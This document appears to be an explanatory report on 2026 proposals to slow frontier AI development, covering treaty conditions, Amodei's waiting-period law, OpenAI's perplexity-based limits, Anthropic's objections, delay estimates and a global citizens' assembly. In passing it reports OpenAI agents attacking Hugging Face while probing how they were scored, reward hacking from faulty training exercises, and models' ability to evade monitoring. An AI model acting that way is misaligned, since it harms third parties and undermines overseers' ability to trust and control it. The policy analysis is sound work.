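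Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers should have a record of solving problems over many years and should agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. There should also be strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project that proceeds with caution. These conditions are more precise than the Statement's two, but Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate.

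The demand for a record of success could keep the ban in place for a very long time. Researchers would have to build that record on systems small enough to be legal, and a sceptic could always say, perhaps rightly, that a superintelligence will behave differently. A treaty could reduce the problem by naming in advance the experiments that would count and requiring a published review every few years. It could also allow larger experiments in secure facilities as smaller ones succeeded. Each larger experiment would give researchers better evidence, but would also make it easier for a government to race ahead if the treaty collapsed.

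Under the draft, the Executive Council would make the final decision on lifting the ban. If this required the agreement of both founding members, either the United States or China could keep the ban in force for its own reasons, perhaps because it expected the other to gain more from superintelligence. If both wanted to go ahead, other countries would have no vote unless the council had admitted them. The two governments, like the voters of a single country, would have a better claim to forbid the risk than to accept it for everyone else.

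## The 2026 proposals to slow down the leading laboratories

The leading AI companies have proposed to keep making AI more capable, but more slowly and only if they meet safety conditions, which is milder than a ban. Their employees asked for the means to do this in July 2026, and on 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan.

### From the employees' letter to the November plans

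On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a way to pause AI worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people have signed. The signatories point out that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

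The signatories aren't asking anyone to slow down yet, which probably made the statement easier to support. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's company response that AI development may one day speed up so much that the world will need to pace it. One signatory said that the idea works only if countries act together, and that a bad version could make things worse.

On 12 September Amodei wrote that the time had come to slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers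 can study, so he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would admit outside evaluators and give them much the same access as employees have, as some banks do with government supervisors. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

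Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise about evaluators, as the political scientist Hélène Landemore recounts in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." The voluntary White House accord followed at the end of the month but set no limit on the pace of development.

### Amodei's plan for a law

In November Amodei moved from voluntary steps to an outline for legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes its main requirements. A company that builds frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, would have to:

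- assess the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents
- submit its models to testing by government agencies or by outsiders that the government has licensed
- admit evaluators who can check its safety practices from the inside
- wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones

The government could also block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions. Because the law would cover internal use, it would apply to tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

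The wait is Amodei's answer to recursive self-improvement. He thinks this comes in degrees, and that people are wrong to treat it as something that either happens or doesn't. At one end, AI writes code to filter training data, which it has done for years. At the other, each AI builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding. The wait would let harmless uses of existing models continue but give people two or three months to examine a new model before it shapes the next. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

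A company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none of them "significant", unless the law required the steps to be counted together. An agency would then have to decide when the steps amounted to a new generation. Amodei would also let the agency lengthen the wait substantially, so much of the law's effect would depend on who ran the agency.

### OpenAI's limits

Altman and Brockman propose that companies agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes and put safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick for such limits.

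Developers first train a language model by having it predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. This stage is pretraining. To calculate perplexity, they give the model text that it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If there are *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

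For example, a model might give the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. The model did as well as if it had chosen between four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss and which is about 1.39 here.

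OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own private code, which it keeps out of the training data. A small fall in this loss can accompany a large gain in ability. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7), and models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1), according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

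Companies would have to guess where to set a safety limit because, as Yudkowsky remarked, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Perplexity also doesn't measure AI against human ability, so somebody would have to work out what loss corresponds to an acceptable margin above it.

Companies might also reach the limits quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, companies would have taken more than two years to reach a limit 0.05 below their current loss. At the new rate, they would take less than four months, which leaves little time to improve the safeguards they need before they can go further.

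### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and praised loss as a research tool, partly because it helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he thought it had serious faults as the basis for a limit.

His main objection is that loss misses everything a model learns later. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and they reward the attempts that score well. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A Chinese commentary by 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives these figures:

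| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to cheat. A company could change its training methods so that the loss looked worse but the model was no weaker, and lose almost nothing by it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that even an honest company's score depends on how it divides text into tokens. If a model treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If it splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/2, its perplexity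 is only 2, although it predicted the whole word no better. Each company also tests on its own code, which may be easier or harder to predict than a rival's. An independent body could remove these two differences by testing every model on the same secret text and calculating the score per character.

Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where a model may learn to get high scores in ways nobody wanted. Anthropic uses thousands of automated exercises for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. The attack on Hugging Face fits this concern, because the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI's software scored them. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also spend the time under a cap looking for better training methods.

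A cap might still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, capability rose about half as fast (with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent) as it did among the best of these models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the result would apply directly to them, since companies under a cap would work much harder on everything it didn't cover.

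Kaplan also wants companies to track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had also allowed for measurements besides loss, so they disagree more about how far to rely on perplexity than about what to measure.

### Adequate safeguards instead of proof

Neither company proposes to wait for a proof of friendliness, which would cover every case that its assumptions allow. Under these plans, a developer would present test results, monitoring records and evaluators' reports, and somebody would decide whether they were good enough. Companies could meet this standard with existing methods, but two careful judges could disagree about the same evidence.

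The plans differ most on who would decide whether a company may proceed. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would each adopt the common limits and promise not to cross one until they could monitor AI well enough. The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Brockman name no outside verifier or government overseer. Amodei would give the decision to a government agency. The agency would not profit from approval, but it would need a definition of "unacceptable risk" and people able to apply it.

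Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports this power but expects officials to make many disputed judgements, because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. His group would prefer to cap the computing power companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips without deciding whether a model is safe. But the cap would weaken as algorithms improved, and officials would still have to judge safety before lifting it.

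### What the companies have done so far

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, has announced a pilot of the same arrangement with OpenAI. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei welcomed.

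Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, for the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays Reuters' observation that this wait is far shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

The six-week postponement will probably have little effect. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is short because research continues in the meantime. When Anthropic starts training in January, it will be able to use whatever its researchers discovered in November and December, so the resulting model should be better than the one it would have trained earlier. But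 Anthropic will go without the new model's help with research for six weeks. If that help would have made research 6 per cent faster, for example, the company would lose about two and a half days of progress.

A wait before each new model can be used in research has more effect, because the delays add up over several generations. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and Lifland gives estimates for two earlier milestones. All of these estimates assume that the wait applies throughout.

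| Length of the wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

These are middle estimates from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they are far below the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. By these estimates, even a six-month wait might not delay superintelligence by a full year, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is usually only slightly worse.

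### Too little, too late?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it". He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to slowing to 50. After reading Amodei's second essay, he changed the 50 to 85, and he thinks the driver has to stop.

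Amodei thinks a stop is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes companies can build AI safely, says Anthropic would stop if it thought otherwise, and expects authoritarian states to get ahead if democracies halt. Lifland's group doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence. It proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

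The main question is how much a short delay would improve safety. If most accidents come from careless training and poor monitoring, a few extra months of testing could prevent many of them. But if nobody yet understands how to control a superintelligence, those months will make little difference unless they lead to a much longer delay. Small measures could still be useful as practice. Lifland sees this benefit in the 14-day wait, since a company that has never kept a new model out of its own research doesn't know how hard that will be.

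### Would a slowdown help China?

Critics of a slowdown worry that it would give away the American lead. If the nearest Chinese developer is about six months behind, as MIRI estimates, and doesn't also slow down, a delay of 126 days would use up roughly two-thirds of that lead, and one or two years would use up all of it.

Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He also wants Congress to pass three bills on chips and export controls to slow China down, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That might preserve the American lead for a while, but it could make Beijing less willing to join the global coordination that Amodei also wants. Lifland notes that Amodei says little about such coordination in his second essay, and thinks the necessary slowdown would last much longer than any American lead.

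### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, often to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable. If testing and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, but a company with $100 million would spend 20 per cent. The established companies could also help to train the evaluators and define the tests.

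Several parts of the plan fit the charge badly, though. The waiting period would burden the leader most, since the company with the best model couldn't use it for research while rivals caught up. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have obeyed the rules. Businesses that want protection usually ask for the opposite. If Congress applied the plan only to companies that can afford to train a frontier model, it would shut out few competitors, because those companies can also afford evaluators. The risk of shutting out competitors would grow if the rules later covered smaller developers.

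Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day the slowdown was announced, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors expected the slowdown to cost the company much.

These replies do less to answer Goertzel's complaint about elitism. Even if the companies are sincere, a handful of executives chose the timing, the measures and the length of the delays. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to lead a "race to the top" on safety, and so encourages its rivals to compete on both. A law could give elected representatives the final decision. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass one. But Trump could veto it, and an override needs two-thirds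 of each house.

### A global citizens' assembly

Landemore and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, propose that a global citizens' assembly set the pace of AI development. The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

Landemore and Tang start from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, which has the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for a temporary lead. They see one such game between companies, inside a larger one between countries.

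The more rivals a company has, the less confident it can be that all of them will hold back. If it has five rivals and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 59 per cent. Landemore and Tang therefore want a way to reassure everyone. This would require inspections, which embedded evaluators could carry out, and a witness all sides trust. Landemore argues that evaluators cannot be that witness if the laboratories hire them and define the acceptable risks, because a rival government would have no reason to trust them.

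Organisers usually choose the members of a citizens' assembly by lottery, then adjust the result to match the population by age, sex, region and education. In a world assembly of 100 people, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and only four from the United States. The girl in Azerbaijan would have about a 1-in-80-million chance of a seat once she was old enough, but many members would live in countries that now have no influence over AI. A sample of 100 is small enough that a proposal favoured by 45 per cent of humanity would still win a majority in about 13 per cent of such assemblies. With 1,000 members this would almost never happen, but long discussions would be harder to run. Members from authoritarian states might also be afraid to contradict their governments, even in a secret ballot.

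Earlier assemblies show that ordinary people can deal with difficult subjects. In Ireland, 99 citizens heard evidence on abortion and recommended a change to the constitution, which 66 per cent of voters approved in 2018. In France, 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate change. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them. The closest precedent is the Global Assembly of 2021, in which 100 people from around the world presented a declaration on climate change at that year's United Nations conference. No government had to act on it, and it had little visible effect.

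The Irish assembly had influence because parliament and the voters could turn its advice into law, but a world assembly would have no equivalent. Landemore and Tang would rely on its credibility instead of coercion, which could work if the main problem is distrust. It would not work on a government that really prefers to win, and Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests that the US government, one of the two that matter most, might prefer that. Companies or states could give the assembly real authority by agreeing in advance to follow its decisions, but they could also withdraw when a decision harmed their interests.

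Time is another difficulty. The Irish assembly first met 19 months before the referendum, and the French one sat for about nine months. Neither had to translate between dozens of languages or obtain secret information from companies. If Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months, an assembly that began work now might report too late. Nor could an assembly rule on each new model within a 60-day wait. It could settle some questions beforehand, such as how large a risk of catastrophe is acceptable and what evidence developers must provide, and leave evaluators to apply the answers. The members would then need to meet again whenever a new model did something they had not foreseen.
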